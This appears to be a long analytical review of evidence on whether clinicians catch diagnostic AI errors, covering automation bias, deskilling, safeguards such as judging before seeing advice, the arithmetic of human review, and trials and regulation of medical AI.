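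In puzzles 11 to 20, these players' final moves were good 69.6% of the time. That rate fell to 20.8% in the next five puzzles and recovered only to 32.8% in the last five. Of the 48 players whose starting score was high enough for a fair comparison, only about four got back to 90% of that score. The moves they chose before seeing the AI's suggestion did not decline comparably, so harder puzzles don't explain the fall.

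Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored about 20% after the change, almost exactly what the players scored at first. The players had some reason to be suspicious by then, because an AI that is right 80% of the time will give four or more bad suggestions out of five less than 1% of the time. But they learned only whether their own final move was good, not whether a suggestion they rejected would have worked, so the surest way to discover that a suggestion was bad was to follow it.

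It is also unclear how much better these players could have done. Liu does not report how often their own first moves were good, and a weak player who stops trusting the AI has less skill to rely on than a specialist reading familiar images. The players were also still improving when the experiment ended, and ten puzzles gave them little time to adjust.

### Why do people sometimes abandon an algorithm?

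Research on algorithm aversion found the opposite problem, that people can react too strongly to errors. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people recruited through a university laboratory and an online platform. Participants forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked for airline passengers. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts beside the true answers. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, which in most studies meant their own.

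People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and almost twice as large in the airline task. But in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model than people who had not. In three of the four, this was true even of those who had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

People lost confidence in the model partly because they expected too much of it. In one of the airline studies, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. People who had seen its forecasts expected about 15, so experience had made their expectations more accurate. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors in every study that tested this, but they lost confidence in a person after seeing that person's larger errors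 in only one.

| | Physicians (Vinas and colleagues) | Chess players (Chong and colleagues) | Forecasters (Dietvorst and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Whether the patient recovered | Whether their own final move was good | The model's forecast beside the true answer |
| Experience before relying on the AI or model | None | None, then 20 puzzles with mostly good advice | 10 or 15 forecasts with visible errors |
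| Alternative | Ignore the label | Keep their own move | Use a person's forecasts |
| Type of choice | Patient by patient | Puzzle by puzzle | Once, for every forecast that counted |
| Response to errors | Most kept following the labels | Partial recovery | Many avoided the model |

Clear feedback may explain some of the difference. The forecasters could immediately see the size of each mistake. The physicians could discover that the AI was wrong only by comparing many patients, because 30% of treated patients failed to recover whatever their label.

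The forecasters also had an obvious alternative in their own forecasts. After seeing the model err, they were about as confident in these as in the model's. A physician who ignored the AI's label had no other way to tell the patients apart, although in the first experiment treating everyone would have been better.

The timing of errors might matter too. The forecasters saw the model's errors before they had relied on it, while the chess players first had 20 puzzles in which the AI usually helped. If early errors damage trust more than later ones, users might abandon a helpful tool that makes a mistake in its first week, or keep relying on one that deteriorates after a year. These three experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether timing matters.

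The type of choice people are given probably matters too. The forecasters had to use the model for all the forecasts that counted or for none of them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Clinicians can usually overrule a diagnostic AI on one patient and follow it on the next, so they may be less likely to abandon it.

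Researchers have seldom tracked how clinicians' reliance changes after an AI makes a mistake. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after errors, but lower trust does not always change what clinicians do. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) suggests that aversion to AI may be one reason experienced doctors in the trial found no more polyps with AI than without it, but the trial did not measure aversion.

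Abandoning an algorithm is also different from catching its errors. The forecasters did not have to detect any mistakes, because the researchers showed them the right answers.

### Does unaided skill fade?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system draws a box around anything on the live video that looks like a polyp. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed when it was off (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

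The study covered 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Treating each colonoscopy as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. According to The Hospitalist, which quotes the researchers, each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

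This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes between the two periods, such as in patient mix or doctors' workload, could also have lowered detection. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. The researchers were surprised that detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. Chance alone tends to produce that pattern, because a centre with unusually good results in one period will usually do less well in the next, but this would not explain why detection fell overall.

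Pedersen and colleagues found no clear loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
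| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. The trial doesn't rule out a meaningful loss of skill, though, because the 95% intervals for the change from the first phase to the last include a fall of about five points in either group, close to the fall in Poland.

The Polish doctors were also still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided detection, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI. If the Polish doctors had only got used to searching less, they might recover faster than if they had forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

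Neither study tested whether doctors caught the AI's errors. Unaided skill is relevant to errors of omission, since a doctor has to find an unmarked polyp without help. But doctors may search more carefully when they know the AI is off, so those who detect polyps well unaided may still miss what a working AI misses. Detection rates are even less informative about false alarms, because rejecting a false mark requires a doctor to recognise that something already on the screen is harmless, which is a different skill from searching.

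Deskilling would make doctors worse at catching the AI's misses, but in this hypothetical example it would lead to many more missed adenomas when the AI was unavailable. Suppose there are 100 adenomas and the AI marks 90 of them. The doctor accepts all those marks and can find 70% of adenomas alone, including 70% of those the AI misses. With the AI on, three adenomas go undetected. If the doctor's own detection rate falls by a fifth, to 56%, between four and five go undetected. With the AI off, the same decline raises the number of undetected adenomas from 30 to 44.

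### What if trainees never learn to check?

Ong and colleagues describe two further worries about trainees, who have not yet developed the skills that experienced endoscopists had. "Never skilling" means that trainees never acquire a skill because the AI always does the work, and "misskilling" means that they learn the AI's mistakes as if they were correct.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*. They followed 372 medical students at three Chinese universities through 12 months of hospital training. The students, supervised by senior doctors, used AI that read medical images and AI that suggested possible diagnoses. They completed questionnaires at the start, after six months and at the end.

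Students who were more involved with the AI at the start later reported greater AI literacy and better critical thinking, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. Average critical thinking scores rose from 4.23 to 4.78 on a 7-point scale. The link was stronger among students with more technology experience and among those keener to master difficult material. Yang and colleagues attribute 38% of the link between involvement and critical thinking to improved AI literacy, but the coefficients they report (0.142 out of 0.237) imply about 60%.

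The study provides little evidence on whether these students could catch an AI error, because it never tested them with one. The students rated their own thinking by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I can identify logical relationships between clinical findings". As part of the measure of involvement, they also reported how far they critically evaluated the AI's recommendations. Students who saw themselves as critical thinkers would tend to score highly on both scales, whether or not using the AI had taught them anything.

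The study also had no comparison group. Students usually become better at diagnosis during a year on the wards, so their scores might have risen as much without AI. And since all of them were supervised, the study can't show whether supervision caused the improvement. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may partly explain why these results look so much better than those of the 111-student trial, in which misleading AI explanations lowered accuracy. But the students in that trial also took a short test instead of working with patients.

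The Norwegian trial has a similar gap. Its inexperienced endoscopists had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so they had already learned the basics. Their unaided detection did not fall over the average of 17 months between the first and last phases, but it might have improved if they had trained without AI. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, so these endoscopists may have had little room to improve.

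Ong and colleagues note that schools adapted to calculators despite fears that children would lose their grasp of arithmetic. They doubt that the comparison is reassuring, because AI is taking over judgement and interpretation, which are central to a doctor's expertise. Calculators also almost never get a sum wrong, so their users seldom need to catch mistakes. Diagnostic AI does make mistakes, and a critical attitude is not enough to find them. The junior residents in the ear study, for example, were usually wrong when they overruled the AI.

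## Which safeguards help clinicians catch AI errors?

The best-supported safeguard is having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, although much of the evidence comes from non-clinicians. Software that checks a clinician's notes afterwards has been tested in much larger trials, but these mostly measured whether the AI catches the clinician's mistakes rather than the reverse. Explanations, comparison images and confidence displays have done little to help people who received wrong advice, so they rank lower, followed by warnings and training.

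### Judging first, waiting or asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely examine each AI suggestion and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of it. They tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements. One made participants choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another hid the suggestion until they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

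The 199 participants were online workers who looked at photographs of meals and chose a similar-tasting replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Those using the forcing designs relied less on wrong suggestions than people who saw the simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. They still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the forcing designs than people who don't.

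Results in medicine are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, and they did least for participants who dislike effortful thinking.

The veterinary radiologists whom Fogliato and colleagues tested gained little from answering first. The table covers the findings on which experts usually agree.

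| | AI shown at once | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| False positives where the AI was wrong | 41% | 36% |

On these figures, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings. Its error rate across all 33 findings was about 6%. Neither difference in accuracy is reliable, but a small loss when the AI is right can easily outweigh a larger gain when it is wrong, because it is right far more often.

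Answering before seeing the AI's flags made less difference for critical findings, where mistakes are most dangerous, than for non-critical ones. Radiologists reported 76% of the non-critical findings that the AI flagged if they saw the flags at once, and 65% if they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Answering first took no extra time (both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image), but when radiologists disagreed with the AI, those who had answered first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

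In Yan's experiment with trainee teachers, answering before seeing advice improved accuracy under misleading advice by 16 points. Answering first may help learners more than experienced readers like these radiologists, who had a median of nine years in practice, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show this. Radiologists may dislike answering first less than Buçinca's participants did, since most of the Brescia residents preferred to see advice after their own reading.

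The evidence is mixed on whether wrong advice misleads people less when they have to ask for it. Liu cites a 2025 study by Nair and colleagues in which misleading advice influenced people less if they had requested it. But requesting advice did not protect the 92 radiologists whom Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues tested in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023). The radiologists had to click a button to see the suggested category for each mammogram, and did so in 84% of cases. They chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

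### Software that checks the clinician's notes

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, clinicians enter their own decisions before an AI tool checks them. The tool, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o to review the patient's record whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician may ignore. For a serious concern, it shows a red alert, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes the final decision.

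An earlier version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored feedback that was correct. Penda therefore made the checks automatic.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at Penda, which randomly gave the new version of the tool to half of its clinicians. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of the visits.

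| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. However, the physicians judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in record-keeping. Pairs of physicians also agreed only moderately on which visits contained errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

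Some clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those for whom it ran silently. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. They may partly have learned what to record to avoid a red alert, since an omission such as missing vital signs also triggers one.

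In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left a red one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who never saw them. After Penda appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers, that share fell to 20%. Over the same period, the tool's reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3%, which was not statistically significant, to 12.7%.

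This improvement was uneven. The 10% of clinicians who resolved the most alerts had almost none outstanding by the end of the study. Those who left the most unresolved got worse again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect they had disengaged. A hospital that tracked only the average would have missed these clinicians.

A later randomised trial tested whether patients benefited. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 patients. An expert panel was more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not.

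After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. It also quotes Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, as saying a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

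The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. At least 289 of those must have involved following an alert only in part, because clinicians fully followed or ignored only 427 alerts. Underreliance was therefore a much bigger problem at Penda than overreliance, and a safeguard that made these clinicians more sceptical would probably have done harm.

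Having the clinician go first also does little about errors of omission. In the earlier study, physicians still found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's final treatment rating was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. For diagnosis, the figures were 20.5% and 46.2%. Penda added the green tick so that clinicians would not wait for an alert that was not coming, but a busy clinician could easily read it as approval. Korom and colleagues did not measure whether clinicians checked their own work less after seeing it.

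### Explanations and comparison images

An explanation is supposed to let the clinician see where the AI went wrong. It could show, for example, that the model relied on something irrelevant in the image. Clinicians need a way to notice such faults. *An Exploratory Study*, a paper on how language models interpret urological images, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians became significantly less accurate when they used a deliberately biased AI, such as one biased against elderly or obese patients.

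Studies give little sign that clinicians use explanations to catch AI errors. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave some radiologists only the suggested category and others a heatmap as well, with the suspicious areas in colour. A third group also got a chart of the features behind the suggestion, such as the shape and density of a mass. The groups' errors did not differ significantly. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

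A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, so the experiment did not test whether heatmaps can reveal that a real model relied on the wrong part of the image. The experiment also split its 92 participants into seven groups of about 13, three for explanations and four for a separate test of warnings, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Real heatmaps have not done much better. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which regions of the scan had influenced those predictions. The second increase was not statistically significant.

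One likely reason is the effort of checking the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem. A heatmap shows the radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still has to interpret that area, which takes most of the effort.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tests a way to make AI diagnoses easier to check. The system shows the AI's diagnosis alongside four other X-rays for which physicians have confirmed that diagnosis. A physician who sees "collapsed lung" can then compare the patient's image with four real examples. In the test, 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each of four kinds of support. The AI was right on two thirds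 of the images.

| Support | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and comparison images | 69% | 27% |

The comparison images may have helped physicians accept correct diagnoses, although the 5-point advantage over showing the AI's diagnosis alone is well within the margin of error. They made no difference when the AI was wrong. The 70% accuracy with comparison images covers only the cases where the AI was right, although Solomon and colleagues describe it as the overall accuracy. Accuracy across all 12 cases would be about 55%, compared with about 52% when physicians saw only the AI's diagnosis.

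They also conclude that physicians fall back on their own expertise when the AI is wrong. The results can't establish this, because the physicians got only 24% of those cases right without AI. The physicians could have copied many wrong diagnoses without scoring lower, as could the primary care physicians whom Xu and colleagues tested. Comparison images are worth testing again on X-rays that physicians usually read correctly but the AI gets wrong.

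Some studies, such as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, include only cases in which the AI's advice is correct. In such a study, an explanation can succeed just by making people more willing to agree. This helps when the AI is right but could do harm when it is wrong, as seemed to happen when physicians using CORA found a citation that appeared to support its answer.

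### Confidence levels and cut-offs

Showing the AI's confidence level could help clinicians decide which suggestions to check, provided that the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one group saw the AI's confidence level whenever the AI was unsure of its suggestion. The forcing designs outperformed both this design and the other simpler one.

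How software converts confidence into a yes or no may matter more. The veterinary AI in the study by Fogliato and colleagues gave a percentage for every finding and added a red triangle at 60% or above. The table shows how often radiologists reported findings just below and just above that threshold.

| | AI confidence 55% to 59%, no triangle | AI confidence 60% to 65%, triangle |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown at once | 20% | 48% |
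| Own judgement first | 25% | 40% |

The radiologists who answered first hardly ever changed their answers, so their 15-point increase must come mainly from the images themselves. The other group's increase was 28 points, which suggests that the triangle accounted for roughly 13 of them. That is a large effect for a symbol that appeared at an arbitrary cutoff, since a difference of a few percentage points in the AI's confidence means little. Showing the percentage without the triangle might avoid this effect, though the researchers did not test it.

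The cut-off at which an AI labels a case positive also affects which errors people make. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used an AI that labelled each mammogram positive or negative, with a cut-off chosen to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

| Who read the mammograms | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
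| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Half of these women had cancer, and the study radiologists recalled far more of the group than the original radiologists had, probably because they came to expect cancer. With the AI, both of their figures moved towards the AI's. A hospital's choice of cut-off therefore probably influences its radiologists too, and a strict cut-off may lead them to miss more cancers and recall fewer healthy women.

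The shift came almost entirely from radiologists dropping suspicions. In their individual readings, they changed 168 assessments from positive to negative after seeing the AI's output, and only six from negative to positive. They were right to drop 111 of the 168 suspicions, but this varied by type of finding. They were right in 30 of 34 cases with an asymmetry between the breasts, but in only 5 of 17 with calcifications. A department could ask for a second look before anyone drops a suspicion about calcifications because of the AI, though this should be tested before it becomes a rule, since it rests on only 17 cases.

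### Warnings, training and rehearsal

Warnings are easy to give, but they don't seem to reduce errors. In the second part of their mammography experiment, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists a video about the pitfalls of medical AI. Others saw a video about its strengths, a video covering both, or no video. The groups' errors did not differ significantly, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

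Training has had similar results. The trial in Pakistan can't show whether its AI course helped, so a better test is an experiment by He and colleagues, which Liu reanalysed. In that experiment, 249 online participants answered two batches of logic questions with an AI's help, and some took a tutorial.

Among people who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial reduced the average self-assessment error from 1.67 to 1.14. But it did not improve accuracy when the AI was wrong (estimated effect −1.4 percentage points, 95% interval −8.9 to 6.0). The interval allows for a small benefit, and clinicians might respond differently to training in their own field. Still, teaching clinicians to judge their own ability more accurately may not help them catch AI errors.

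Older research on diagnosis has similar findings. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that checklists, pauses and other measures used at the moment of decision improve diagnostic accuracy more than teaching clinicians about bias in advance.

Rehearsing with wrong advice is more promising in theory. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes that hospitals plant wrong advice among practice cases and afterwards tell clinicians which errors they missed. Penda's clinicians got quick feedback on their own mistakes and seem to have learned from it.

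There is little direct evidence that rehearsal would teach clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes. In the closest study, by Becker and colleagues, students found more rare targets when extra images made the targets seem more common. If planted errors worked the same way, they could make clinicians more suspicious of all advice, including the correct advice that Penda's clinicians already underused. A trial of rehearsal would therefore need to measure both how many bad suggestions clinicians catch and how often they reject good ones afterwards.

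## Can a clinician's review make a fallible diagnostic AI safe to deploy?

A clinician who reviews an AI's output will correct some of its mistakes and overturn some of its right answers. Review improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the right answers overturned, and a good model gives the clinician many more right answers to overturn than mistakes to correct.

### The arithmetic of review

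Let a be the share of cases on which the model is right. Of those cases, k is the share that still end with the right answer after review. Of the cases on which the model is wrong, c is the share that end with the right answer. Then

joint accuracy = a·k + (1 − a)·c

Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases, and the clinician reviewing it keeps 97% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the clinician would correct an average of 20 of the model's 50 mistakes but replace an average of 28.5 of its 950 right answers with wrong ones. Accuracy after review would be 94.15%, slightly worse than the model alone.

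Review raises accuracy only if the clinician corrects more wrong answers than they reject right ones, which means (1 − a)·c must be greater than a·(1 − k). In this example, the clinician would have to correct more than 57% of the model's mistakes instead of 40%, or keep about 98% of its right answers instead of 97%. In the next table, k stays at 97% and c at 40%, and only the model changes.

| Model's accuracy | Right answers lost, per 1,000 cases | Mistakes corrected, per 1,000 cases | Accuracy after review |
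|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 80 | 85.6% |
| 90% | 27 | 40 | 91.3% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 20 | 94.15% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 4 | 96.4% |

Above about 93%, this reviewer makes the model's output worse. In practice, k and c would probably change with the model, since clinicians who come to trust a very accurate tool may overturn it less often and catch fewer of its mistakes.

In two experiments, clinicians who used an AI were less accurate than the AI itself. In the ear study by Yi and colleagues, this was true of all three groups of clinicians. It was also true of the physicians who used CORA, the system that Chanda and colleagues tested. The published counts imply that these physicians corrected 31 of CORA's mistakes but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. In 61 of those 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it.

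These clinicians still did much better with the AI than without it. Most trials test only whether the AI helps the clinician, which is a separate question from whether the clinician improves on the AI's own diagnoses.

The formula also counts all errors as equally harmful. If the 20 corrected mistakes were missed cancers and the 28 or 29 correct answers lost were unnecessary recalls, most people would want the review. In the mammography experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the AI alone found 69% of cancers and cleared 96% of healthy women, while radiologists using it found 75% and cleared 86%. If six women in 1,000 had cancer and these rates stayed the same, the radiologists' review would find one more cancer for every 2,800 women screened and lead to about 280 more recalls. Radiologists would probably recall fewer women in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but a hospital would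 still have to decide how many more recalls it would accept to find one more cancer.

A department could also send cases where the reviewer and the model disagree to a second clinician. In the 95% example, if each case has only two possible answers, they disagree on about 49 cases in 1,000. The final accuracy would exceed 95% if the second clinician settled more than 59% of those correctly. This would not correct the 30 mistakes that the reviewer accepted, and a second clinician who has seen the same wrong advice may be misled too.

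### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that a fallible AI and a human reader can work safely together comes from the MASAI trial, whose final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and determined whether one or two of them would read the images.

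| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. They matter here because they include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result met their standard by a small margin.

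AI-supported screening found about 74 more cancers than standard screening but had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may therefore have been so slow-growing that they would have caused no symptoms for years, or ever. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue), which is somewhat reassuring. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

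MASAI does not show that radiologists are good at catching the AI's mistakes. No group had its mammograms read by the AI alone, so the trial can't separate the radiologists' contribution from the AI's. It also achieved its results with 44% less reading by radiologists, an average of a little over one reading per mammogram instead of two. The British screening readers whom Taib and colleagues tested missed many of the cancers that their AI had left unmarked. The same could have happened in Sweden even as the programme improved overall, because the AI found other cancers that radiologists would have missed.

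### The Epic sepsis model

Review can also fail because the problem isn't visible from the reviewer's position. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. The model warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez describes a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its area under the curve, a measure of how well it separated patients with sepsis from the rest, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

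Those figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of these and missed 44, while raising about 159 false alerts. A clinician might well notice that seven out of eight alerts were false. The misses are much harder to notice, because about 95% of the patients without an alert did not have sepsis. The absence of an alert therefore looked reliable, although it lowered a patient's risk only from 6.6% to 5.4%.

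A clinician who sees one patient at a time can't discover how often the model misses cases, because that requires counting results across many patients. The test covered a single health system and measured the model's performance, not its users'. Clinicians may themselves have recognised many of the cases it missed, so the test doesn't show how many patients the model harmed.

An algorithm can be flawed even when each of its outputs looks reasonable. Sánchez also describes an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much a patient would cost and treated that as a measure of illness. Because health systems spend less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, it selected too few Black patients. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had no reason to suspect this. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure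 of illness raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### When the model is better than the reviewer

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. Most diagnostic models receive all of a patient's information at once. MAI-DxO instead simulates a panel of experts who decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, and revises its working diagnosis after each result, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

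EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Physician review can make such a system less accurate even if physicians overturn only a small share of its correct diagnoses. Suppose a physician reviewing the difficult cases could solve 36% of those that MAI-DxO gets wrong. That figure is probably too high, since those cases are likely to be hard for people too. In 1,000 cases, MAI-DxO would make 170 mistakes, and the physician would correct 61 of them. Review would then improve accuracy only if the physician overturned fewer than 61 of the 830 correct diagnoses,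 or about 7%. For the emergency cases, the same calculation gives a limit of about 12%. The physicians using CORA ended up wrong on about 10% of the questions it had answered correctly.

The calculation changes when the gap in accuracy between the model and physicians is smaller. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. A reviewer as accurate as those physicians could overturn about a quarter of the model's correct diagnoses and still improve on its overall accuracy.

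MAI-DxO's cases were simulations, and the physicians worked alone, without the specialists they could normally consult. Nobody tested what happens when a physician reviews the system's diagnosis. A physician who can follow its reasoning might do better than these figures suggest, or might just agree with it. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital to compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study will show how accurate each is with real patients, but it can't be used to estimate k or c, because that requires physicians to see the system's diagnosis before they decide.

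### What the rules ask of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include most medical AI, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

These duties do not yet apply. According to Sánchez, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. For AI built into regulated products, which includes most AI medical devices, the start date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. For stand-alone high-risk systems, it moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

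On the available evidence, awareness of automation bias protects clinicians only weakly. Flawed advice misled the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, and warning videos made no clear difference to radiologists. Sánchez adds that a hospital could meet a human-oversight requirement by having someone countersign each recommendation without examining it.

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides how to apply these conditions, and it revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026.

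The exemption assumes that clinicians can judge a recommendation if they can see the basis for it. The CORA experiment tested this almost directly. Its physicians resisted wrong answers well only when the cited passages did not seem to support those answers. Access to the evidence may therefore help clinicians reject some errors but make other errors more convincing.

Radiologists' guidance is more cautious. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) wrote *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* on behalf of five professional societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They expect people to recognise when an output makes no sense for a particular patient, because people understand context and the software does not. But they warn of automation bias, especially when radiologists are tired or short-staffed. They want hospitals to test each tool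 on their own patients before using it and to keep checking its accuracy afterwards, and they hold the people who design and operate it ultimately responsible.

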